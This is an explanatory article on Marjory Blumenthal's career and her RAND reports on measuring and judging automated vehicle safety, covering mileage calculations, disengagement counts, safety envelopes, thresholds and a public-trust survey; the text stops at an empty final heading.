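# Marjory Blumenthal on evidence and the governance of automated vehicles and AI

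## Blumenthal's career and the problem of proving a driverless car safe

Marjory S. Blumenthal is an American technology policy researcher who has worked on the public consequences of computing since the early 1980s. Her fullest arguments about evidence and regulation concern automated vehicles (AVs), whose computers do all the driving, at least under specified conditions. They arise because a company must decide whether its cars are safe before the cars have driven far enough to have a meaningful crash record. Blumenthal wrote most of this work with colleagues, chiefly at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation. She has not published an overall doctrine of evidence-based governance, so any account of her general outlook is partly inferred from joint reports.

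### From Congress to RAND

Early in her career, Blumenthal worked at the Office of Technology Assessment, which analysed scientific and technical questions for Congress. According to its archive, *The OTA Legacy*, the act that founded the Office dates from October 1972, and it closed on 29 September 1995. Blumenthal directed the project that produced *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984), a study of factory robots, computer-aided design and programmable machine tools. Her team expected little change in total national employment during the 1980s, but thought the technology would worsen unemployment for some people and regions and could have an enormous long-term effect on jobs.

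For each major study, the Office's staff assembled a panel of experts and interested parties and had it criticise drafts. The staff sought a wide range of views instead of a consensus, and kept responsibility for the conclusions. The RAND team's later consultations resemble this method.

After working as a manager at General Electric Information Services, Blumenthal became the founding executive director of the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board. The board, established in 1986, gives the federal government independent advice on computing and communications. The board's study committees consist of people without direct financial interests in their topics, according to the National Research Council's *Beyond Productivity* (2003).

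According to the OECD's *Marjory Blumenthal*, she moved to a leadership post at Georgetown University in 2003 and joined RAND in spring 2016. Between Georgetown and RAND, from 2013 to 2016, she was executive director of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside scientists, engineers and executives who advise the president. She coordinated its recommendations on subjects such as big data, privacy and the future of cities. A press release from RAND (2016), dated 6 June, announced her appointment as director of the Science, Technology, and Policy program, which supports the OECD's date for her arrival. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Marjory Blumenthal* gives 2013 as the year she left the board and 2008 as the year she joined RAND, but neither date fits the other records.

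Blumenthal spent a year in 2021 and 2022 directing the Technology and International Affairs Program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute, where she continued to write about AVs. The Quello Center's undated biography, *Marjory S. Blumenthal*, lists her more recent roles. She consults through her own firm, MSBlumenthal LLC, holds fellowships at the Future of Privacy Forum and the American Library Association, remains an adjunct researcher at RAND, and supports a federal information-literacy initiative at the Institute of Museum and Library Services.

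### Level 4 and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from none to full. At Level 4, the vehicle performs every driving function, but only under conditions its developer has specified. A Level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere a person could. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018), the earlier of Blumenthal's two RAND reports on the subject, concentrated on Level 4.

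The specified conditions make up the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). A developer can define an ODD by geography, weather, lighting, road markings, time of day or other factors. A shuttle that follows a fixed urban route at low speed has a fairly simple ODD, while a truck hauling freight between states needs a very different one. As development proceeds, the developer tries to enlarge the ODD by showing that the vehicle operates safely in more conditions. Until the developer has shown this, a trained safety driver, in the vehicle or at a remote station, stands ready to take over.

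This complicates any comparison with human drivers. If an AV drives only in dry weather on a few well-marked city streets, its crash rate might look excellent beside the national average, which includes driving on icy rural roads at night. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues therefore insist that the data for AVs and human drivers come from the same ODD, because otherwise the comparison is probably biased.

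### How many miles would be enough?

Even a well-matched comparison needs a great deal of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how much. They started from the fact that human drivers kill many people in total but very few per mile. In the United States, 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so the rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

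Google's fleet, then 55 cars, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015 without a death. This offers little reassurance about safety, because at the human fatality rate one would expect only 0.014 deaths over that distance, and ordinary human drivers would have completed it without a death nearly 99 times in 100.

To find the distance at which a clean record starts to carry weight, let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile. The chance of getting through a mile without one is R = 1 − F. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of n clean miles in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Now take a vehicle exactly as dangerous as the human average, and find the distance at which a clean record would be only a 5% fluke:

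Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

Because F is tiny, ln(R) is almost exactly −F. The formula then reduces to

n ≈ −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Driving 275 million miles without killing anyone would show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, and when the average is three, chance alone produces zero about one time in twenty.

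Kalra and Paddock converted the distance into time by imagining a fleet of 100 test cars, larger than any they knew of, driving 24 hours a day, 365 days a year, at an average of 25 miles an hour. The fleet would cover 100 × 24 × 365 × 25 = 21.9 million miles a year and would need about 12.5 years to drive the full distance.

Most of the assumptions here make the task look easier than it is. The calculation assumes that the cars never stop for charging or repairs and never kill anyone. If one death occurs during the test, the two researchers' formula for imperfect vehicles raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, or nearly 20 years of driving. The calculation also treats the car as one unchanging product, although developers revise the software constantly. A reader might reasonably relax only the confidence level. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components,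 though few people would consider that proof that a whole car is safe. At that level, the cars would have to drive about 64 million miles without a death, which would take roughly three years.

Most people want to know how safe the car is, or whether it is safer than they are, and a perfect test showing that it is no worse than human drivers doesn't answer either question. Kalra and Paddock worked through those questions too, for injuries and crashes as well as deaths. The table gives the miles needed at 95% confidence and, in brackets, the time the same fleet of 100 cars would take to cover them driving nonstop. The distances in the last row also give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

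| What the test has to establish | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
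| Rate lower than the human one, if the car is truly 20% better | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The crash column is the most promising, since a large company could drive those distances. But crashes and injuries are what human drivers most often fail to report (one estimate puts the unreported share at 60% for crashes and 25% for injuries), so the human figures in that comparison are unreliable. The human death rate also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Small improvements are far harder to detect than large ones. If AVs cut deaths by 5% instead of 20%, demonstrating the improvement would take 215 billion miles.

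People who repeat the 275 million figure tend to omit that it uses the death rate for all American driving and applies to vehicles that can drive anywhere. For a Level 4 vehicle, one would substitute the human death rate inside its ODD. The required distance is inversely proportional to that rate, so if the rate is half the national one, the test must be twice as long.

A larger fleet would accumulate miles faster. *Autonomous Vehicles and Federal Safety Standards*, a 2017 RAND paper by Laura Fraade-Blanar and Nidhi Kalra, considers roughly this approach. If regulators let companies sell 20,000 AVs and each drove 12,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 240 million miles in its first year. That would be enough to detect almost any difference in crashes and injuries, and a difference in deaths if it exceeded 55%. But regulators would have to expose the public to the cars to get these results,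 so they could not use them to decide whether to allow that exposure in the first place. Fraade-Blanar and Kalra accepted this and proposed a rising cap on sales, with each increase conditional on performance so far.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" and needed other methods alongside road testing, such as simulation, staged scenarios and pilot studies. They expected some uncertainty to remain even then, and they wanted regulators to plan from the start to collect new evidence and revise their rules. Kalra later co-wrote the 2018 report with Blumenthal, which considered driving behaviour that might predict crashes as part of the evidence for safety.

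### The gap in federal standards

Every new car sold in the United States already has to meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. In 2017 there were 73, covering matters such as brakes, side-impact protection and the integrity of the fuel system. Manufacturers certify their own compliance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, then buys randomly selected vehicles and tests them. The states handle most regulation of drivers, issuing licences and writing traffic laws.

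This division of labour works when the driver and the vehicle are separate. An AV combines them, so neither authority clearly covers the driving itself. When the 2018 RAND report came out, the *Daily Herald* pointed out in *How should we measure safety in driverless vehicles?* that no government driving test existed for a car driven by a computer.

Fraade-Blanar and Kalra illustrated the gap with an imaginary car that conforms to every federal standard but whose software drives it headfirst into the nearest wall. Its maker could sell it in the United States without an exemption. NHTSA would quickly investigate and get the car off the market, but the standards would have given nobody a reason to stop the sale beforehand. Liability and reputation would deter any real company from selling such a car, but the deliberately absurd example shows that compliance is no evidence of how well the software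 perceives the road and responds to it.

The standards could also keep a good AV off the road. Many are written for cars with human drivers and so require mirrors, pedals or a steering wheel, which a driverless car doesn't need. When Google's AV division asked how the standards applied to its designs, NHTSA said that 11 of the 17 standards at issue might need new rules. A company could instead apply for an exemption. One basis for an exemption was showing that a new safety feature protected people at least as well as the standard did. An exemption on this basis covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

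For an ordinary design change, such as replacing a mirror with a camera, one can check for equal safety by testing whether the human driver sees as much as before. This test doesn't work without a human driver, because a wide field of view does not show that the software will brake for a child. So a safe AV might fail the standards and a dangerous one might pass. Changing the rules would probably take years, partly because nobody yet knew what the right rules were.

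### Uber's request and the Tempe crash

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing the ride-hailing company's AVs, approached RAND in the summer of 2017 for a framework for measuring AV safety that could help public discussion. Blumenthal led the project. In their acknowledgments, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues credit Noah Zych and his team at Uber with the financial support that made it possible. In the summer of 2019, the same unit asked RAND how to establish that AVs were acceptably safe and which approaches appealed to different groups. That request led to Blumenthal, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2020), *Safe Enough*. The report's summary, reprinted on Safe Home Alabama's *Safe Enough* page, confirms that Uber asked for the study but does not state who paid for it.

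Uber had a stake in the answer, because any AV developer gains if the public adopts a standard by which its own cars do well. The committee rules of Blumenthal's old board at the National Academies would have barred anyone with that kind of interest from the study. As a precaution, the RAND team consulted Uber's competitors, including Waymo, Tesla and Toyota's research institute, along with safety advocates and federal officials. The formal reviewers also included an AV researcher from the University of California, Berkeley. Those consultations make it less likely that the framework simply suited Uber, though readers may still ask which recommendations a developer would have found uncomfortable.

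In March 2018, while the RAND team was at work, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber suspended its testing. Uber had requested the study the previous summer, so the crash did not prompt it (techyes, 2018, reposting an article from The Verge). A single death could not establish how dangerous Uber's cars were compared with human drivers, but it showed that people outside the industry were already bearing the risk of a technology whose safety nobody could yet measure. When the report appeared that October, Blumenthal stressed public trust as much as engineering: "The success of autonomous vehicles requires public trust." She said that developers were following different paths and that a common reference point could help them move toward safer vehicles and earn that trust.

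## 2018: measuring safety before there is a crash record

Blumenthal, Fraade-Blanar and their colleagues at RAND wanted to find out what companies and regulators could measure while AV crashes were still too rare to support conclusions. They drew on research in engineering, epidemiology, business and public policy. They tried out draft ideas on developers, safety advocates and officials, held a workshop in May 2018, and revised their framework repeatedly in response to comments.

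The consultations revealed a disagreement that no framework could settle. Many developers thought the public had to accept some risk and uncertainty now to get the long-term benefits of AVs. The safety advocates wanted companies to be clearer about the risk and to reduce it as far as possible, preferably to zero.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues also had very little data, because companies kept their driving records private and in incompatible formats. The team could propose what to measure but could not check how well the measures worked.

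### Settings, stages and measures

The team decided to judge whole vehicles instead of their parts. Camera tests show how well a car detects its surroundings, but not how much safer that makes it. Whole-vehicle measures also apply to any company's design. The framework sorts these measures by where the car is driving, how far along its development is, and what they count.

Engineers can test an automated car in a simulation, on a closed course or on public roads, with or without a safety driver. They can repeatedly simulate a toddler running into the road without endangering anyone, but the results are only as good as the simulation's match to the real world. Radar and camera signals are particularly hard to simulate. On a closed course, engineers can test the whole physical car among dummies and balloon cars, but with little of the disorder of a real street. Public roads have that disorder,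 but testing there makes other road users part of an experiment without their consent.

The stages are development, when the company builds and corrects the car; demonstration, when it shows outsiders what the car can do; and deployment, when it releases the car to the public. A company may be in several stages at once, since it develops the next version while the current one is in service.

Lagging measures are counts of actual harm, such as crashes, injuries or deaths. Leading measures are counts of driving behaviour thought to predict harm, such as traffic infractions. Blumenthal described leading measures as "key" in a later slide presentation, *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety*. Their advantage is that such behaviour occurs more often than harm does. Suppose human drivers in some ODD committed one infraction every 1,000 miles. By the same arithmetic that gives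 275 million miles for deaths, an AV would need to drive only about 3,000 miles without an infraction to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher.

### One measure in several places

The meaning of a traffic infraction count depends on where and when the infractions are counted. During development in a simulator, the number of red lights a car runs is useful to its engineers. Nobody is in danger, so the team treated the figure as a matter for the company.

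During development on public roads, the same count of infractions indicates whether the car obeys the law in surroundings that the company controls only by choosing the ODD. Each violation may now endanger a member of the public, and the team considered the count a measure of public safety. The count still needs careful interpretation, because a safety driver who brakes just before the car runs a red light keeps that infraction out of the record.

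In a demonstration on a closed course, the car performs set manoeuvres, and an infraction suggests that it isn't ready for the public. The test puts no member of the public at risk, but the result helps determine whether the company will later expose people to the car. After deployment, the fleet covers enough miles for the company to calculate a meaningful infraction rate and use it to find what needs correcting.

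The next step is to compare that rate with the rate for human drivers, but ordinary cars don't record infractions. Police records include only the violations that an officer noticed and acted on, so the team preferred counts made by the vehicle. Researchers could get a human baseline by fitting instruments to ordinary people's cars, provided the drivers were representative and drove in a similar ODD.

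Since 1 July 2026, rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) have allowed police officers to issue a notice to an AV's manufacturer for an alleged traffic violation. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. These notices will give outsiders some information about infractions, but as with other police records, a fleet may collect fewer of them simply because fewer officers are watching.

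### Disengagements and the four tests

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues proposed four tests for any measure. A measure should be valid, meaning that it tracks safety, and reliable, meaning that repeated measurements are consistent and objective. It should also be feasible to collect at a reasonable cost and hard to manipulate. They used their own judgement to apply the tests to some sample measures.

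| Sample measure | Valid | Reliable | Feasible | Hard to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per mile on public roads | High | High | Medium | High |
| Serious injuries per mile in simulation | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Infractions recorded by the vehicle, per city block | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Disengagements per closed-course scenario | Low | Medium | High | Low |

A disengagement occurs when a person takes over control from the automated system. Counting disengagements has poor validity as a safety measure because the decision to take over reflects the person as well as the car. A nervous driver, or one whose employer wants early intervention, will disengage more often than a relaxed driver in an identical vehicle. The count is also easy to manipulate, and doing so can be dangerous, because a company that wants a low number can encourage its drivers to wait longer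 before taking over. Companies define and record disengagements differently, so comparisons between companies are unreliable, and human driving has no equivalent measure.

One possible fix is to simulate what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened, as Waymo did. But the measure then depends on the simulator's accuracy instead of the driver's judgment. Drivers may also start to intervene too readily if they know that only necessary takeovers will count.

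The measure's main strength was that companies were already collecting it. RAND's *The New AV Challenge* (2018), a commentary Blumenthal wrote for Axios, attributes its wide use to California's early reporting requirement. The last set of annual reports before the state changed its rules covered more than 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025. In the accompanying release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the California DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

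California dropped the requirement on 28 April 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV accepted the industry's argument that many disengagements are routine or precautionary and indicate little about safety. Companies testing with a driver must now report takeovers only when the driver is responding to a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. Companies testing without a driver must report immobilisations, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. The rules also require monthly reports of mileage and hard braking. The new reporting began 120 days after the rules took effect, or late August 2026 if counted from their adoption.

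The change removes much of the noise that the RAND team complained about, but the company still makes the first judgement about whether a driver was responding to a failure. A car can also work as designed and still misjudge a cyclist, and some companies may not call that a malfunction. The RAND team thought well-defined disengagement counts might remain useful until companies had a proper demonstration stage, and had not recommended abandoning them at once.

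### Roadmanship

A car can obey every traffic law and still be dangerous, for example by merging so hesitantly that other drivers have to swerve. The team coined the term "roadmanship" for the ability to drive safely without creating hazards and to respond well to hazards created by others, even if the best response is illegal. They wanted to measure it objectively, using the physics of moving vehicles and existing technology, while allowing for both the official and unofficial rules of the road.

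Blumenthal and her coauthors considered several existing measures as possible components. Some researchers count near misses, but observers disagree about what qualifies. Others count sudden changes of speed, or measure the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. If an AV is 20 metres behind a car and gaining on it at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds.

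If another driver cuts into the gap 8 metres ahead of the AV, at the same closing speed, the time to collision drops to 1.6 seconds, although the AV has done nothing wrong. If the AV then brakes hard, it also scores worse on a count of sudden braking. A developer who wanted a good score would then have a reason to weaken the AV's evasive action. The team therefore insisted on separating the initiator of a hazard from the responder, which most existing measures failed to do.

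The team's preferred measure was based on the safety envelope, an idea from aviation. The envelope is a boundary around the vehicle, defined by distance, time, speed or permitted manoeuvres. Evaluators would record how often the boundary is violated, who caused each violation, and how quickly the vehicle restores the margin. The team suggested drawing the boundary with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model that researchers at Mobileye, an AV technology company, published in 2017. Under its rules, a car keeps a safe distance ahead and to the side, respects right of way, and takes extra care where something blocks its sensors' view. The model also assigns responsibility when a car breaks a rule.

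The industry had no agreed definition of the envelope in 2018. A company that sets a narrow envelope will record fewer violations than one that sets a wide envelope, even if their cars drive identically. Scores would be comparable only if someone imposed a common definition, and Mobileye, which the team had consulted, would have an interest in which one was chosen.

### What regulators should watch

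Fraade-Blanar and colleagues advised regulators to focus on whether testing a car under development endangers the public, rather than on whether the car is improving. Engineers improve a car partly by finding its faults, so a week full of simulated crashes may be productive. If outsiders judge a company by those results, it has a reason to avoid difficult tests. On public roads, they advised regulators to watch crashes, infractions and roadmanship, and to leave the company to work out why a crash did not happen.

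One objection to this is that a safety driver's rescues may keep the public safe today, but frequent rescues suggest that the car isn't ready to drive alone. The team responded by treating disengagements as evidence at the demonstration stage, when the car is tested at development milestones and the results could be shown to people outside the company.

For a demonstration, the company would keep the system fairly stable and test it within its stated ODD, except when checking that it recognised the ODD's limits and responded safely. Ideally, competitors would use a common protocol with set scenarios and an agreed standard for passing. Someone would have to decide whether the company, the government or a third party would certify the result. Developers would inevitably design their cars to pass, so the protocol would need protection against gaming. In the team's view, even a good result would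 be limited evidence of safety: "at best, it shows the vehicle is not unsafe."

The advice to leave development alone suited companies such as Uber, which could keep their internal failures private. A public demonstration stage under common rules would have suited them less, and none existed when the team proposed it.

California's 2026 rules contain something similar. A company must test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can apply to test without one, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, a vehicle would average about a tenth of a crash over that distance, so a record without crashes proves almost nothing about safety. The system failures and braking events that the company must report with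 its application are probably more useful evidence, but they come from the company's own testing rather than from scenarios that every company has to face.

### Measuring a car that keeps changing

Every measure of this kind needs data from miles driven, and an AV's software may change before it has driven enough of them. Miles driven before an update reflect how the old software drove. If the company discards them after each update, and updates arrive daily, it will never have enough data. It could discard them only after major updates, but then someone has to define "major". The number of changed lines of code is a poor guide to how much the driving has changed, and a company that decided for itself could choose the starting date that made its record look best.

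The team suggested a moving average over a recent period, or a weighted version that never entirely drops the past:

Aₙ = W × Dₙ + (1 − W) × Aₙ₋₁

Here Dₙ is the rate in the latest period, Aₙ₋₁ is the previous average, and W is the weight given to the latest period. In the team's example, the latest month gets 60% of the weight and everything before it gets 40%. Suppose a car has averaged 10 infractions per 1,000 miles and an update reduces the rate to 4. After one month the average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4, and after two it is about 5. The team said the measure should "forgive but not forget", and with these weights the influence of the old software shrinks by 60% each month.

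The same delay can make a car look safer than it is after a bad update. If the rate rises from 4 to 10, the average after a month is only 7.6. A larger W shortens the delay but leaves less data in the average. With equal mileage each month, the average contains as much statistical information as (2 − W)/W months of driving, which is about 2.3 months when W is 0.6 and 19 months when W is 0.1. Two months may be enough to measure infractions, but for deaths it would discard nearly all of the evidence. The formula also doesn't account for mileage, so a month with very little driving gets the same weight as a busy one. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues presented the method as a starting point and called for more research.

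### Do leading measures predict harm?

A leading measure is informative about safety only if vehicles that do badly on it go on to cause more harm, and the team could not demonstrate this connection for AVs. There is some evidence of it for human drivers. Studies from the 1990s found that drivers with more infractions later had more crashes, and the connection was strongest for right-of-way offences such as failing to yield. The team assumed that this might apply to AVs but acknowledged that it might not.

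Obeying red lights may be weaker evidence of safety for software than for a human driver. A person who often runs red lights may be impatient or inattentive, and those traits could cause crashes in many other situations. Software doesn't have those traits, so it might stop at every red light and still fail to recognise a child in an unusual costume.

The case for the safety envelope has a similar gap. The team argued that crashes can happen in countless ways but almost always involve a violation of one of a few basic driving rules. Even if that is true, a fleet with more violations would not necessarily have more crashes, because most of its violations might be harmless. The team nevertheless rated envelope violations "high" for validity, judging by how closely the idea resembles safety rather than by crash data.

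The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports some of these doubts but does not settle the question. In its decision on disengagements, California relied on arguments about why drivers take over, not on a statistical comparison with later crashes. While drafting the braking rule, the department also narrowed its definition of a reportable event because the earlier version might have included sensible, responsive braking. Hard braking can matter. Federal regulators investigated Cruise, a robotaxi company, over inappropriate braking that had led to rear-end collisions. But one company's fault does not show how well braking counts predict crashes across the industry.

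During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly, and emergency dispatchers had to call the company 31 times to get vehicles moved. A stationary car can block a fire engine while keeping a perfect safety envelope. The 2018 framework did not single out such events, but California's immobilisation reports now cover them.

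The new reports should make it easier to test whether leading measures work, since researchers could compare a fleet's braking events with its crashes. But once a company moves its cars from a testing permit to a deployment permit, it can stop reporting braking events, though it must keep reporting crashes. Researchers would then have to compare braking during testing with crashes during deployment, and the company may have changed the software in between.

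## 2020: deciding what counts as safe enough

A company with a perfect count of crashes or infractions still wouldn't know how many are acceptable, or whether outsiders would believe the count. Blumenthal, Laura Fraade-Blanar, Ryan Best and J. Luke Irwin addressed both problems in *Safe Enough* (2020). As in 2018, they consulted people in industry, government and safety research. This time they also surveyed the public, according to the preface on Safe Home Alabama's site.

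In slides on the report, Blumenthal divided the ways of assessing safety into measurements, processes and thresholds. Measurements record how the cars drive and what harm they cause. Process evidence covers how the company built and manages them. A threshold is the level of safety, in numbers or in words, that the cars must reach. The team thought no single approach was enough, since judging whether a car is safe enough requires both a threshold and evidence, such as a crash rate, to compare with it.

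### What a braking count leaves out

Blumenthal called measurement "gold standard but elusive", because AVs had too few crashes to count and the leading measures were immature. Her example was hard braking, which has four possible meanings even though it looks like a sign of trouble.

| | Danger present | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Car brakes hard** | Appropriate reaction | False positive |
| **Car does not brake hard** | False negative, leading to a crash | Appropriate avoidance |

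A count of hard braking is the sum of the two boxes in the top row and leaves out the bottom row. An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Two fleets each drive a million miles and meet 100 dangers in which only hard braking will prevent a crash.

| Invented figures, per million miles | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard for a real danger | 98 | 60 |
| Brakes hard for no reason | 2 | 40 |
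| **Total hard braking** | **100** | **100** |
| Fails to brake for a real danger | 2 | 40 |

The braking rates are identical, but Fleet B crashes 20 times as often. If a software update makes Fleet B overlook ten more dangers, its braking count falls to 90 and its crashes rise to 50. Anyone watching only the braking count would think the cars had improved.

Needless braking creates its own risks. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, discuss "phantom braking", in which an AV stops for no reason that the driver behind can see. They imagine a robotaxi fleet that is rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars, while the company blames the other driver every time.

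To separate the boxes, someone has to judge whether a danger was present. That usually takes video or sensor records, which the developer holds. Even those records may not show a danger that the sensors missed, if the pedestrian jumped clear and nobody reported it.

### Process evidence and safety cases

A company can produce process evidence before its cars have driven a mile. Compliance with regulation is one form, but it is limited because the federal standards don't cover the driving software. Blumenthal saw more promise in technical standards, which developers were increasingly adopting. Koopman and Widen list several, including ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in vehicle electronics, and UL 4600, which covers safety cases for autonomous products. These standards require a company to look for hazards, analyse the risks and reduce them, but don't prescribe a particular sensor or algorithm.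 American regulators don't require carmakers to follow them, which Koopman and Widen find remarkable compared with the practice in other life-critical industries.

Such an analysis might have caught a problem before the Tempe crash, where crossing outside a crosswalk was a factor in the pedestrian's death. Koopman and Widen argue that an AV needs a good model of how people break the rules, including pedestrians who cross this way. Before the test cars went onto the road, a reviewer could have asked how the software handled such pedestrians.

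Process evidence indicates how much attention a developer pays to safety, but a careful developer can still build a dangerous car. Developers can't analyse a hazard nobody has thought of, and Blumenthal's slides put a question mark beside the car's response to unanticipated circumstances.

A safety case combines process evidence and measurements in one argument. Suppose a company claims that its cars are acceptably safe to carry passengers without a driver in one part of a city. It would break this claim into smaller ones, for example that the cars yield to pedestrians at night, and support each with simulations, closed-course tests or road data. It would also explain why the evidence supports each claim. A critic can then challenge a specific step, perhaps by pointing out that the night tests used only adult-sized dummies.

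Blumenthal paired safety cases with safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how a company treats risk. Safety culture includes, for example, whether an engineer who finds a problem can delay a launch. A well-written safety case is worth less if managers discourage people from reporting evidence against it, and outsiders have few ways to find out whether this is happening.

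They may not see the safety case either, since companies keep much of this material confidential. The team recommended that developers work together on templates for public versions. A common template would at least expose omissions, such as a company's failure to explain how its cars respond to school buses when every company had to do so. Each company would still choose which evidence to summarise, so readers could check the reasoning more easily than the facts behind it.

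### Three thresholds

Blumenthal rated each threshold on how convincing it is as an idea and how well it works in use.

| Threshold | In concept | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Human driving | Strong | Weak |
| The best the technology can achieve | In development | In development |
| An absolute goal, such as zero deaths | Weak | Strong |

Most people instinctively compare an AV with a human driver. In *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* (2020), Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar argued that the public would trust AVs only if they were at least as safe as people expect conventional cars to be. The standard depends on which human driver is chosen. An average driver's record includes drunk and distracted driving, so a sober, attentive driver sets a higher standard. The comparison also has to use the same kinds of roads. In Pennsylvania, according to Koopman and Widen, the death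 rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. Data on human driving within a particular ODD were scarce, and the team wanted government to support research that would supply them.

AVs that are only as safe as human drivers may also not satisfy people. Liu and colleagues (2018), whom Koopman and Widen cite, found that people might tolerate AVs four or five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance might require a hundredfold improvement.

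A threshold based on the technology avoids the need for a human baseline. One version requires the company to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. The threshold rises as the technology improves, but the best available car might still be dangerous. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman raises a similar problem with "absence of unreasonable risk", the criterion behind American vehicle recalls. He imagines a city full of AVs that drive like average 18-year-olds. Regulators might find no specific defect that would justify a recall, yet the streets could be more dangerous than before.

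Absolute goals are the easiest to apply. Vision Zero, a road-safety policy that aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries, requires no data on human drivers, and a single death shows that a fleet has fallen short. But no form of road transport meets this goal, and a regulator who enforced it literally would keep every AV off the road. As Blumenthal put it, "Life is full of risk." Another absolute goal, minimum endogenous mortality, allows some risk. This principle from German rail safety limits a technology's added risk to a small fraction of the death rate in the age group least likely to die.

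RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017) found that allowing AVs on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver would prevent more road deaths than waiting until they were nearly perfect. But a regulator could not have applied the 10% rule at launch, because by Kalra and Paddock's figures it would take 11 billion miles of driving to demonstrate even a 20% reduction in deaths.

The team proposed combining the approaches in a series of steps, which Blumenthal drew as a staircase. For each goal, the company gathers measurements and process evidence and compares them with a threshold set for that goal. Meeting the threshold lets the company move to the next goal. The goals might be testing with a safety driver, then testing without one in a small area, then a citywide taxi service. The early decisions would have to rely mostly on process evidence, because the vehicles would have driven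 few miles. Each step supplies driving data for the next and limits how many people a mistaken decision would endanger. Because software keeps changing, a workable version would also need rules for returning a company to an earlier step.

### Whom the public believes

A public statement about safety combines evidence with a threshold and comes from a source. One of Blumenthal's examples was a fatal crash rate lower than the average human driver's, reported in government statistics. The team wanted to know which kinds of information would change people's minds.

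In April 2020 they surveyed 2,203 members of the RAND American Life Panel, a nationally representative internet panel of more than 6,000 adults. Each participant saw 20 imaginary scenarios. In each scenario, eight sources of information were strongly or mostly favourable about the safety of AVs, strongly or mostly unfavourable, or gave no information. For instance, the crash rate might be strongly favourable, while a safety advocacy group was mostly unfavourable and the federal government gave no information. The participant then rated the safety of AVs from 0 to 100. *Age Differences in the Influence of the Source and Content of Safety-Related Messages*, by Best, Fraade-Blanar and Blumenthal, describes the method in detail.

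Because the combinations varied, the researchers could use regression to estimate how much each source moved the rating when the others stayed the same. Afterwards they asked participants to rank the eight sources directly. The 2020 results, as Blumenthal presented them, were these:

| Source of information | Rank people gave it | Rank by measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| AV crash rate | 1 | 1 |
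| Safety advocacy group's position | 2 | 6 |
| Federal vehicle requirements | 3 | 5 |
| AV near-miss rate | 4 | 4 |
| Federal government's position | 5 | 3 |
| State or local government's position | 6 | 2 |
| Friends and family | 7 | 7 |
| AV company's position | 8 | 8 |

People said they preferred advocacy groups to governments, but governments had more effect on their ratings. Crash rates ranked first in both stated preference and effect, and the company's own position ranked last. The later reanalysis by Best and colleagues, which adjusted for age and gender, ranked state and local government first in influence, crash rates second and companies seventh. The broad pattern was the same, but the survey isn't strong evidence of which source has the most influence.

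The participants were also old, with an average age of 58 and only 123 under 35. That matters because younger participants responded more to favourable crash rates and messages from companies. The scenarios did not specify who had collected the crash data, so a rate published by a company might persuade people less than these results suggest.

Best and colleagues disclose that Uber paid for the data collection, though the finding that people have little trust in company statements did not favor Uber. Best now consults for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and Fraade-Blanar works there, but neither had ties to Waymo at the time of the research.

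### Waymo's record against human drivers

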